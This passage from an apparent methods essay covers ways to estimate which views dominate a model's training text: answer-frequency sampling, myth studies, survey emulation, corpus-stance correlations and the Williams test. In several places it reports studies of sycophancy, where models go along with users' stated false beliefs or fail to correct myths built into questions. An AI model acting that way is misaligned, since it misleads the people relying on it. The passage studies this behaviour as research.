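To get one estimate for the whole corpus, the tester has to weight each style by its share of the relevant text. If forums supply 60% of that text, news 30% and textbooks 10%, the lay view's estimated share is 56%. With weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, it is 45%, and the expert view has the larger share. The tester has to get these weights from the corpus or a proxy, because they can't be read from the model's completions. Even with the right weights, the estimate is approximate, because any prompt could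 come from more than one kind of document. In the earlier example with forums and textbooks, weighting the two prompts correctly gives the expert view 0.8 × 27.5% + 0.2 × 87.5%, or 39.5%, when its true share of the text is 35%.

Completion rates would be most useful for models with private training text, but developers usually release only the final version of the base model, if they release one at all. A tester can still vary the prompts and sum over wordings with only the final version. A large lead for one view across every style of prompt is reasonable evidence that the view is more common in the text, but a narrow lead could disappear at a checkpoint the tester can't see.

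## Asking a model directly and counting its answers

When no base model is available, a tester can still ask a post-trained model a question many times and count its answers. The *zero-shot answer frequency* of a view is how often a model gives that view when asked directly, without worked examples, across repeated samples and different wordings of the question.

### How to take it

Suppose the question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The tester writes four neutral wordings, each with two answers to choose from. Half the prompts list the lay answer first and half list it second, because models often favour an option for its position. The tester then takes 50 samples of each of the eight prompts at a temperature of 1, starting a new conversation every time so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. The result might look like this (invented figures):

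| | Lay answer | Expert answer | Refusal or no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay answer listed first | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Expert answer listed first | 40 | 130 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 220 | 60 |

The lay view appears in 30% of all 400 answers, or 35% of the 340 that take a side. The tester should also report the 60 refusals, because the model might have given either view had it answered. If it had given the lay answer in all 60, the lay share would be 45%.

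The two option orders also need separate rows, because a model that always picked the first option would give each view 50% overall and so appear to favor them equally.

The wordings of the question shouldn't say who holds the view. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models shifted towards an endorsed answer in proportion to the endorser's expertise, even when the answer was wrong. Even neutral wordings can suggest different kinds of document, as they do for base models, so the tester should compare the results from each wording before averaging them.

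### A 55/45 split can look unanimous

Testers often set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable answers. The model then always gives its most likely answer, which hides how close the alternatives were. If a model gives the lay answer a probability of 55% and the expert answer 45%, the lay answer's frequency depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Frequency of the lay answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
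| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0 | 100% |

On 100 such questions, this model would give the lay answer every time at a temperature of 0. A second model that assigned each lay answer a probability of 45% would never give it. The models' probabilities differ by ten percentage points, but their test scores would differ by 100.

One sample per question at a temperature of 1 would give a fair average over the 100 questions, but it would be too few to measure how the answers split on any one of them. Distinguishing a 55/45 split from an even one takes about 400 samples per question.

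### What post-training adds

Post-training can make a model's answers much less varied than its training text. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A all 200 times. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

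They measured such failures by *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In this example it is 0.3. For OLMo 2, the average distance over five tasks rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Further training on computer code did not have this effect on another model, Qwen2.5, so the cause seems to be training to follow instructions rather than extra training in general.

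The prompts in these tests stated the right distribution, whereas Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, used ordinary questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions at a temperature of 1. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers had essentially the same content, whether right or wrong. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. The rate was 5.5% for a small post-trained Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model, so a tester can't apply one correction to every model.

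Models can also be nearly unanimous on questions that people debate. *MillStone* (2025) lists 21 issues, including net neutrality, felon voting and golf, on which models took the same side in more than 95% of their answers. The training text probably contains both sides of most of these debates. So if a model gives the expert view 98% of the time, that view could make up 98% of its training text on the question, or only 60%.

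Post-training can also change which answer a model favours. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that training models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 11 percentage points when users stated a false belief. Other training may favour expert views. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that both models tested, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated scientific conclusions more highly than either lay people or scientists did, and suggests that developers may train models to trust scientific sources to reduce misinformation.

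Advice about relationships may be another case. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models' advice with that of a Reddit advice forum. The models differed most from the forum on the posts where its users agreed most, and the top comments on those posts overwhelmingly favoured leaving the partner. Developers may have trained the models to be cautious about such advice, although the comparison doesn't show this. One forum is also only a small part of a training corpus.

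Varying the prompt restores some of the lost variety. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as survey respondents, the distance between its answers and those of real people was 0.46. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the respondent's description reduced this to 0.36, while changing only spacing, punctuation and the opening words had little effect. The researchers do not know why reordering the options changes the answer the model gives most often, so the more varied answers are not necessarily a better guide to the balance of views in its training text.

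### Fifty psychological myths

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four post-trained models to judge 50 statements from a book of popular myths, such as that we use only 10% of our brains, that handwriting reveals personality and that lie detectors work accurately. The models had to answer "True" or "False" first and then explain. The researchers counted unclear answers separately as "mixed belief".

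| | Share of myths believed |
|---|---|
| First human panel | 63% |
| Second human panel | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% |
| Llama 4 (17 billion) | 8% |

The human results came from an earlier study of psychology students. Another study of the same myths, with 829 people, found a rate of 43%. The human rate therefore depends on who takes part, but all three human rates are well above the models' rates.

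Each model's percentage is the share of myths it called true, and Koopman and Zuccon don't describe asking a model about any myth more than once. GPT-4o's 24% means it called 12 of the 50 myths true. If asked repeatedly, it might have called each of those 12 true 55% of the time or 100% of the time, and it might have been close to calling some of the other 38 true.

They also put "I truly believe" or "I'm very sceptical of" before each myth. Models generally accepted the most myths when the user expressed belief and the fewest when the user expressed doubt. A tester who used only one of these wordings would therefore get a biased estimate of how often a model gives each answer.

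Longer arguments had a larger effect on some models. Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a passage defending each myth and put it in the prompt. Agreement with the myths rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but was only 4% for Llama 4. (Each of the 50 myths should count for two percentage points, so the odd percentages suggest that these totals leave some out.) With passages refuting the myths, agreement was 8% for GPT-4o and zero for the others. The models could therefore produce both sides of the argument, though they usually gave only one when asked directly.

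Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have been trained on more text refuting the myths than supporting them, but they did not test this. They say low belief in myths may also emerge in language models for some other reason, and they mention that developers select good-quality training text and add safety measures. They propose training OLMo 2 further on text that supports or refutes the myths to see how its answers change.

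### Other myths and newer models

Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, gave each prompt 14 times to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0. The prompts covered 20 misconceptions about the brain and learning, such as the idea that children learn better in their preferred "learning style". When asked whether each statement was correct, the models were wrong 26% to 27% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for educators in most earlier studies.

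The researchers then wrote questions that assumed the myths were true, such as one asking for exercises to unlock the unused 90% of students' brains. The models did not point out the misconception in 51% to 66% of their replies. Asking them to correct unsupported assumptions reduced this to between 14% and 24%. These replies are harder to interpret than direct answers, because a model can go along with a question without asserting the myth. Richter and colleagues also dropped 64 "do not know" answers, which a tester should include in the total.

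Some newer models almost always reject well-known myths. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected eleven vaccine myths, even when the user was a "convinced believer". Such results are reassuring for people who consult the models but of little use for estimating text shares, because a lay answer frequency of zero on every myth can't show which myths were common in the training text and which were rare.

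*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) found the opposite pattern. The study gave statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and reports error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. However, its results for individual statements show that people agreed with the myths only about 22% of the time on average, and wrongly failed to agree with the facts about 28% of the time. Both figures are too low to produce an overall error rate of 36.2%. The myths would be poor examples of majority error in any case, because none had the support of more than 37.2% of this well-educated sample.

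None of these studies of myths tested a model released in 2026, so their figures may not apply to current models.

### Playing a respondent or predicting a survey

A tester can also ask a model what other people think. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey. In *emulation*, the model plays a respondent and answers in its own words 100 times, and another model sorts the replies into the survey's four options. In *estimation*, the model predicts the percentage of people who chose each option.

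They tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better:

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
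| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were better at emulation in every case, while post-trained models were better at estimation except in the smallest pair. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, did best, with a distance of 0.142.

Giving each option an equal share would have scored 0.271. By this measure, the base models' emulated answers beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat equal shares in 20 of 21 on a measure that penalises an answer less if it is close to the right one on the survey's scale. The post-trained models did much worse than equal shares at emulation, even though the researchers had raised the models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

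Other results favour direct estimates for post-trained models. On the 100 survey questions used by Jang and colleagues, the distance from the real answers was 0.22 for GPT-4o's direct estimates and 0.46 for its role-played ones. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern for most general-purpose models across nine tasks. However, Centaur-70B, a model built to simulate human behaviour, came second when it played individuals and last when it described the population.

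These studies compared models' estimates with surveys of people, so they show how well models predict shares of people, not shares of text. A model might estimate public opinion well because its training text includes published polls, even if most of that text on the question opposes the majority view. Direct estimates therefore don't reveal text gaps, though they may help a tester find likely survey gaps to check with a real survey.

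Role-play has a similar limitation. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), eight models played ordinary people judging contracts, and most gave answers closer to lay people's than to legal professionals'. The models may have been predicting lay opinion without sharing it. Nguyen and colleagues asked separately what a model agrees with and what most people agree with, which helps distinguish these possibilities.

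### Asking how common a statement is

A more direct approach is to ask the model how often people say something. *On Fact and Frequency* (van de Sande, Acar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2. The researchers started with 211 false claims about climate change and kept those that each model had correctly called false. They had a model rewrite each claim in six less certain ways, for example as a question, with "may", or with a phrase like "it is believed that".

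Rewriting the claims stopped the models from labeling about 25% of them false. For phrases like "it is believed that", the figure was about 50%. This is partly reasonable, since "some people believe the earth is flat" is true.

The researchers also asked the models to rate from 1 to 100 "how frequently people make a statement of this type". They averaged five replies for each rewritten claim and tested whether the average predicted a change of verdict. When the rating was ten points higher, the odds of a change were about 2.0 times as high for GPT-4o mini, 1.3 times for Llama 3 and 1.6 times for DeepSeek-V2. The relationship was statistically significant for all three models but weak for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2.

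The result links two of a model's judgments but doesn't show that either is accurate. Some of the link may come from the wording, if phrases like "it is believed that" both sound common and make a sentence harder to call false. The researchers call the work exploratory and say the correct frequencies are impossible to know, so they couldn't check the numbers.

A model answers without searching its training text, so its frequency rating is an estimate rather than a count, and a rating of 60 out of 100 has no defined unit. The question is also about what people say, which includes conversations that nobody wrote down. Refutations could even raise the estimate for the view they reject. If many articles begin "Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and then deny it, a model could rate the lay view as frequent when its share of the text is low.

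Models can sometimes reproduce the frequencies of simple terms. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a probability distribution over the names of US states, and the average of ten replies was close to the names' frequencies in RedPajama. When asked simply to name a state, the model kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. RedPajama is only a proxy for Claude's training text, and the model may have based its distributions on which states are large or famous.

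*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses a model's internal representations, rather than its answers, to predict how often terms occur in its training text. A formula fitted on one model also worked on another, so the method might help when the training text is private. Like a phrase count, though, it measures how often terms appear, not which view the text asserts.

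A tester could check frequency ratings on a model with public training text, such as OLMo 2, by labelling a sample of the training documents about each claim and comparing the labels with the ratings.

### Questions chosen by the model's own mistakes

A testbed built from questions that the model gets wrong mixes popular errors with wrong guesses. Suppose a tester starts with 100 popular misconceptions and 900 obscure facts, each with two possible answers. The model repeats 60 of the misconceptions. It has learned 360 of the obscure facts and guesses the other 540, getting 270 wrong. Keeping only the questions it gets wrong leaves a testbed of 330, of which just 60 (18%) involve a popular error.

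The selection also sets the model's baseline score on these 330 questions at 0%, so almost any method will seem to improve on it. If the tester asks the same questions again, the model will guess about 135 of the obscure ones correctly and score about 41%, even if it repeats every popular error.

The tester also can't use the model's wrong answers as evidence that the lay view is more common in its training text. The tester chose questions the model got wrong, so all the answers would be wrong whatever the text contained. TruthfulQA had a milder version of this problem, because Lin and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right.

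Van de Sande and colleagues did the opposite, keeping only claims that the model had called false. This suited their question, which was whether models change their verdicts, but every model therefore started at 100% and could only get worse. It also left the three models with different sets of 181, 136 and 110 claims, which makes their results harder to compare.

A tester can avoid these problems by choosing questions from surveys and expert sources before querying the model. The survey should show that most people give the same wrong answer, since a question that people get wrong in many ways has no single lay view. If the tester wants to analyse the model's errors separately, they should use one set of samples to identify the errors and a fresh set for the baseline. Selecting questions with a different model is less reliable, because models trained on similar web text probably share many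 errors.

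## Whether model answers follow the training text or public opinion

Researchers can tell whether a model's answers follow its training text or public opinion only if they measure all three on the same questions. The Supreme Court study by Xu and colleagues does this for political opinions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compares training text with model answers on broader policy issues but includes no survey of the public.

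### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Political scientists had surveyed Americans about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each question, between 1,500 and 2,158 people chose either the court's decision or the opposite. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight post-trained models from 2024 or earlier. They used three prompt formats, with the options in both orders, and took five answers to each prompt, so each model gave 30 answers per case. This let them compare the percentage of each model's answers that agreed with the court to the percentage of survey respondents who did.

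The researchers searched five open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, C4, the Pile and the web collection OSCAR) for keywords and the names of the parties in each case. They used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters to rate each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly supportive), then averaged the ratings. This average differs from the share of text on each side, because a 3 could come from neutral documents or from an even split between strong supporters and strong opponents. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's. The paper's main text gives the number of documents in this comparison as 80, but an appendix gives it as 60.

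The public and the text often disagreed:

| What the court decided | Public agreeing | Average rating in Dolma (3 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Employers can't fire people for being gay | 83% | 4.75 |
| States can execute people by lethal injection | 79% | 2.25 |
| Schools can't use race to decide who gets a place | 85% | 2.73 |
| State prosecutors can obtain a president's tax records | 61% | 1.51 |
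| Judges can give juveniles life without parole without finding them beyond reform | 29% | 4.01 |

In at least 12 of the 32 cases, Dolma's average rating was on the opposite side from most of the public. Some of these ratings may be wrong, for example if the labelling model treated an article that only reported a ruling as supporting it. Across all the cases, the correlation between public agreement and Dolma's ratings is about zero. This makes the cases a useful test, because a model that follows the text will not automatically seem to follow the public too.

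The two OLMo models give the clearest comparison because Dolma is the corpus they were trained on, not a proxy for it. OLMo Instruct's answers correlated with Dolma's ratings at 0.63, and those of an OLMo version trained only on example answers correlated at 0.57. Neither model's answers correlated significantly with the public's, and the same was true of most of the other models.

Three models were exceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model correlated significantly with both RedPajama (0.53) and Democratic respondents (0.48). T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with Dolma, RedPajama or OSCAR, perhaps because its training text also included many other languages.

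Measurement error probably does not explain why model answers correlate more strongly with the training text than with public opinion. Random noise usually lowers a correlation, and the text ratings are noisy while the survey percentages are precise. However, 32 cases are too few to rule out a modest correlation between model answers and public opinion. With that many cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a real correlation of 0.3 would often go undetected.

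### Comparing two correlations

A model's answers might have a significant correlation with the training text and a non-significant one with public opinion, but this does not show that they are closer to the text. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) call this inference a common fallacy in *cocor*, which presents software for comparing correlations. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives an example from a study of 73 programming students. Their grades had a significant correlation of −0.22 with the ratio of two finger lengths on the right hand, and a non-significant correlation of −0.13 with the same ratio on the left. The difference between the correlations was far from significant (p = 0.46).

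The two correlations in the Supreme Court study also share a variable, the model's answers, so chance variation in those answers affects both. The *Williams test* takes this into account. Let r_T be the correlation between the model and the text, r_P the correlation between the model and the public, r_TP the correlation between the text and the public, and n the number of questions. The test calculates

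t = (r_T − r_P) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r_TP)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r_TP)³]

where r̄ is the average of r_T and r_P, and K = 1 − r_T² − r_P² − r_TP² + 2·r_T·r_P·r_TP. With 32 questions, the difference is significant at the 5% level if t is above about 2.05 or below −2.05.

Suppose r_T is 0.63, as for OLMo Instruct. The other correlations in this table are invented:

| Model and public (r_P) | Text and public (r_TP) | t | Significant difference? |
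|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 2.49 | yes |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1.60 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.56 | yes |

In the second row, the correlation of 0.63 is significantly different from zero and the correlation of 0.30 is not, but the gap between them could still be due to chance. The third row has the same gap, but its text and public opinion resemble each other, so chance variation in the model's answers affects both correlations in a similar way. That makes the gap stronger evidence of a real difference.

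By this test, the answers of GPT-4o and the two OLMo models correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than with the surveyed groups. The larger Llama 3 model's correlations with RedPajama and with Democrats did not differ significantly. T0's correlation with the public was significantly higher than its correlation with the court's votes, but not significantly higher than its correlations with the corpora, so T0 is not good evidence of a model that follows public opinion.

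Borderline results need caution for two reasons. First, Xu and colleagues print the formula with r_T where the factor 1 + r_TP should be. If they also used that version in their calculations, t in the second row would rise to 2.05, close to the threshold for significance. Second, the test assumes normally distributed data. García‐Pérez compared ten such tests in simulations and preferred the Williams test, but found that its error rate could be far too high with some non-normal distributions. A model that gives the same answer almost every time produces shares bunched near 0% and 100%, which are not normally distributed.

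### Eight policy issues

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* appeared in 2025, and a 2026 revision added OLMo 3. The researchers sampled six datasets rather than searching for documents about particular cases. Four were for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The other two were for post-training, one containing example answers and the other containing better and worse answers to the same prompts.

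The stance labels for eight policies give each dataset a score on each policy. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the stance score is

(S − O)/(S + O)

The text gap is the number of documents that support a position minus the number that oppose it, divided by the total of the two, so it ranges from −1 to 1. In the Dolma sample for OLMo 2, 1,513 documents supported more environmental protection and 376 opposed it, which gives a text gap of 0.60.

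The researchers scored the models on 239 statements from online guides that help European voters choose a party. They paired six versions of each statement, including a negation and a reversal, with each of 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. If a model agreed A times and disagreed D times, its score for the statement was (A − D)/(A + D).

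The OLMo 3 base model's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of its corpus, Dolma 3. For Pythia, a base model trained on the Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and not significant. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only eight issues. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.99 for OLMo 3 and −0.08 to 0.93 for Pythia. These intervals overlap heavily, so there is little evidence of a real difference between the two models.

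Post-training datasets contained a smaller proportion of political documents, but these were often more one-sided. This table gives stance scores calculated from the study's document counts:

| Policy | Dolma (OLMo 2) | The Pile | Example answers (OLMo 2) | Preferences between answers (OLMo 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
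| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.56 | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.78 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | −0.36 |

For OLMo 3, the stances in the example answers were significantly stronger than those in the pre-training data on five of the eight issues. The preference data had significantly stronger stances on three.

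Base models mostly leaned the same way as the post-trained ones, but only weakly, because their answers were less consistent. The study can't show whether post-training strengthened the models' opinions or just made their answers more consistent. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, but this is weak evidence because one post-training dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the other for only 10.

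### The wording of the issues affects the correlation

A high correlation across these eight issues may largely reflect that the text and the models both lean left. The left usually supports four of the policies, and the study classes the other four as right-leaning. A left-leaning corpus and a left-leaning model will both have mostly positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the others. This alone produces a high correlation, even if the model's strongest opinions are not on the issues where the text is most one-sided.

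In the table, the scores for Dolma and the example answers have a correlation of 0.93. If each right-leaning policy is reworded as its opposite, so that "restrictive migration policy" becomes "open migration policy", its scores change sign. Support then always means the left-leaning position, and the correlation falls to 0.45. The documents are the same, so about half of the original correlation came from the choice of wording. Repeating this check on the models' scores would better test whether their opinions match the text issue by issue.

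The text and the questions can also cover different topics. The statements about open foreign policy were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were more often about the Middle East, the war in Ukraine or US trade. A match on that issue could therefore reflect a general political leaning rather than views in the text on the question itself.

### The same pattern with opposite majorities

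Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and ignores whether they are close. In this invented example, the percentages are the lay view's share in each source:

| Question | Text | Public | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 35% | 75% | 70% |
| 4 | 45% | 60% | 75% |

The model's answers have a correlation of 1 with the text and −0.4 with public opinion. But on every question, the text mostly asserts the expert view, while the model and the public both favour the lay view. On average, the model's share differs from the text's by 37.5 percentage points and from the public's by 7.5.

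Researchers need to report the average difference between shares as well as the correlation. The correlation alone would suggest that this model follows the text, even though the survey is a much better predictor of the answer the model usually gives.

Neither political study does this for text and model answers, and their scores would need converting first. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* gives more weight to statements on which a model answers consistently. If a model scores 0.8 on one statement supporting a policy and −0.2 on another, the ordinary average is 0.30, but the weighted score is (0.8² − 0.2²)/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.60. The corpus scores aren't weighted this way, so a corpus and a model with the same score would not necessarily support the policy equally.

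### A match with one corpus is a match with many

Because the pre-training corpora in the policy study are so alike (their average correlation was 0.96), a match with a model's own corpus is weak evidence that this corpus in particular shaped its answers. Such similar corpora must have similar correlations with any model. García‐Pérez gives the limits: if two corpora have a correlation of c with each other, and a model has a correlation of r with the first, its correlation with the second must lie within

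c·r ± √[(1 − c²)(1 − r²)]

The OLMo 3 base model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, which has a correlation of 0.956 with RefinedWeb. The model's correlation with RefinedWeb must therefore be between 0.76 and 0.99, so it would appear to match RefinedWeb too, even though RefinedWeb is not in its training data.

Xu and colleagues found that the answers of all the models except T0 and BLOOMZ correlated significantly with the opinions in Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. This included GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data is private. Their developers may have used similar web text, or post-training may have given the models similar opinions that happen to resemble those on the web.

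The labelling could also explain part of the match. Both studies used language models to judge the documents, and in the Supreme Court study the labelling model was one of the eight models tested. If a labelling model tends to interpret ambiguous documents as supporting the side it favours, and most other models favour that side too, the corpus scores would resemble the models' answers more than the text itself does. The human checks limit this problem, but a rank correlation of 0.68 does not rule it out.

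Neither study changed the training data, so neither can show that the text caused the answers. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text with different balances of opinion.

### Evidence that post-training creates some opinions

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a different conclusion about where models' opinions come from. They gave seven pairs of base and post-trained models short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and had them choose which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and order, and asked which country had acted less justifiably. Their main analysis used the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models' answers usually switched to the other country when the question was reversed, as they should if they reflect a real preference.

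Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, while the post-trained models often had clear preferences. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its average score for favouring China corresponds to a probability of about 46% before post-training and 95% after. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction expected from its developer's home country, though only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

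This is good evidence that post-training can create a strong preference that the same test does not detect in the base model. The base models may still have learned a preference from their text. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a forced choice between two letters may fail to reveal one, and they did not measure the balance of opinion in any corpus. The policy study also found weak stances in base models, but they mostly pointed the same way as the stances after post-training. Together, the results suggest that post-training often strengthens an existing leaning and sometimes creates or reverses one. A tester therefore can't assume that the most common view in a post-trained model's answers is also the most common view in its pre-training text.

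### From political opinions to questions with a right answer

A survey may not show which view dominates the training text on questions where lay people and experts disagree. In the Supreme Court study, public opinion was almost unrelated to the text ratings, and the match may be no closer on factual questions. Testers can follow the study's procedure by measuring the public, the text and the model on the same set of questions. They can always use the lay view's share, so they don't have to choose which side of each question to count as support.

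The link between training text and answers may be weaker on factual questions than on questions that depend partly on values. A model may be able to use what it has learned about joints to work out whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, even if most passages on the question are wrong. Learning more facts about executions may not settle whether a state should execute people. Post-training may also favour the expert view, whatever the balance of views in the text.

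Training aimed at factual accuracy can also change a model's political answers. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that reward models, which score answers during post-training, tended to prefer left-leaning statements when they were trained to prefer true statements to false ones. Differences in writing style did not seem to explain most of this preference.

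The medical claims in *Diagnosing our datasets* are closer to lay–expert questions. For these, the correlation between text and answers was only 0.28, but it was based on just 12 claims. The choice of questions could also lower such a correlation. Suppose a model's lay share equals the text's lay share plus random variation with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the text shares have a standard deviation of 25 points, the expected correlation is 0.78. If a tester keeps only questions on which the lay view clearly dominates the text, and the standard deviation of the text shares falls to 8 points, the expected correlation drops to 0.37, although the model follows the text just as closely.

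A study of this kind should therefore include many more than 12 questions, with a wide range of text shares. Suppose a model's answers have a true correlation of 0.6 with the text and 0.3 with public opinion, and the text and public opinion are uncorrelated. The Williams test would need about 120 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

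## When the more frequent view does not win

If a model's answers exactly matched the proportions in its training text, a view with 70% of the text on a question would get 70% of the probability. Comparing finished models with existing corpora can't establish whether this happens. In several experiments, researchers wrote or edited the training text so they could hold constant how often each answer appeared and vary something else.

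### Random slips and consistent rules

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, each with one correct worked solution and one wrong one. In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

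The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong)]

A model that only reproduced frequencies would score exactly 50%. It would split its probability evenly between the two solutions in the text and give nothing to the wrong solutions that never appeared. With two or four wrong solutions per correct one, the baseline falls to a third or a fifth. These are the results for models with 86 million parameters:

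| Wrong solutions to each problem | Correct share if the model matched frequencies | Correct share measured |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a random slip | 50% | 59.0% |
| Two, with random slips | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Four, with random slips | 20% | 36.1% |
| One, from a consistent false rule | 50% | 48.8% |
| One, with a fixed number added to the first product | 50% | 55.6% |

When the errors were random, the model gave the correct solution more probability than its share of the text. A second corpus, with a different error generator, gave almost the same result (59.4%). When each problem had four wrong solutions, the correct one made up only a fifth of the text but got over a third of the probability. The wrong ones together still got 64%.

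The rows for two and four slips come from a separate run, in which a single slip gave a correct share of 56.3%. In that run, the lead over the baseline grew from 6 to 16 points as errors became more common, but part of this growth came from differences in solution length. Krestnikov concludes only that the advantage did not shrink.

The correct solution had no advantage against a consistent false rule. The 48.8% figure is slightly below half because the false solutions were shorter. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave correct solutions to new problems between 49.3% and 50.7%. Against random slips, models of the same sizes gave correct solutions 54.5% to 56.8%.

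True text also had no advantage over consistently false text in a test on Wikipedia paragraphs. Krestnikov replaced names throughout half the training text, for example always changing "France" to "Japan" and "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models then scored the true version of a new paragraph above the false one only 46% to 49% of the time.

The models usually preferred the consistent false rule when it was more common than the correct one. In models with 3.5 million parameters, the false solution scored higher on 53% of problems when the two were equally common. This rose to 72% when 60% of the training solutions were false, and to 90% when 80% were. These figures are percentages of problems, not shares of probability. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly on each problem would favour the false solution every time once more than half of the training solutions were false.

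### How one-to-one comparisons exaggerated the effect

Much earlier work compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which overstates the correct answer's lead because of mass splitting. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, this comparison put the correct solution 27.6 points above the baseline, about three times the 9.0 points found when all the wrong solutions were counted. Another common measure is the proportion of problems on which the correct solution scores higher per token. This was 87.4%, or 37.4 points above chance.

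For smaller models, whether there seemed to be an effect depended on the measure. They scored 72% to 89% on the per-token comparison, but assigned correct solutions only 19% to 44% of the total probability. The low totals are partly an artefact, because small models assign too much probability to strings that do not appear in their training text. In the second corpus, correct solutions had an advantage in models with as few as 12 million parameters.

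The first version of the paper used one-to-one comparisons to argue that models reject a false system more strongly when it takes longer to describe. Krestnikov withdrew that claim after counting all the wrong solutions. A later experiment suggests that how strongly a model rejects errors depends on whether it can predict them. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the correct share in a 474-million-parameter model was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were unpredictable. However, the model still gave the correct answer more probability than the particular wrong answer in the text. It may have learned the arithmetic less well.

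### Popular misconceptions are consistent errors

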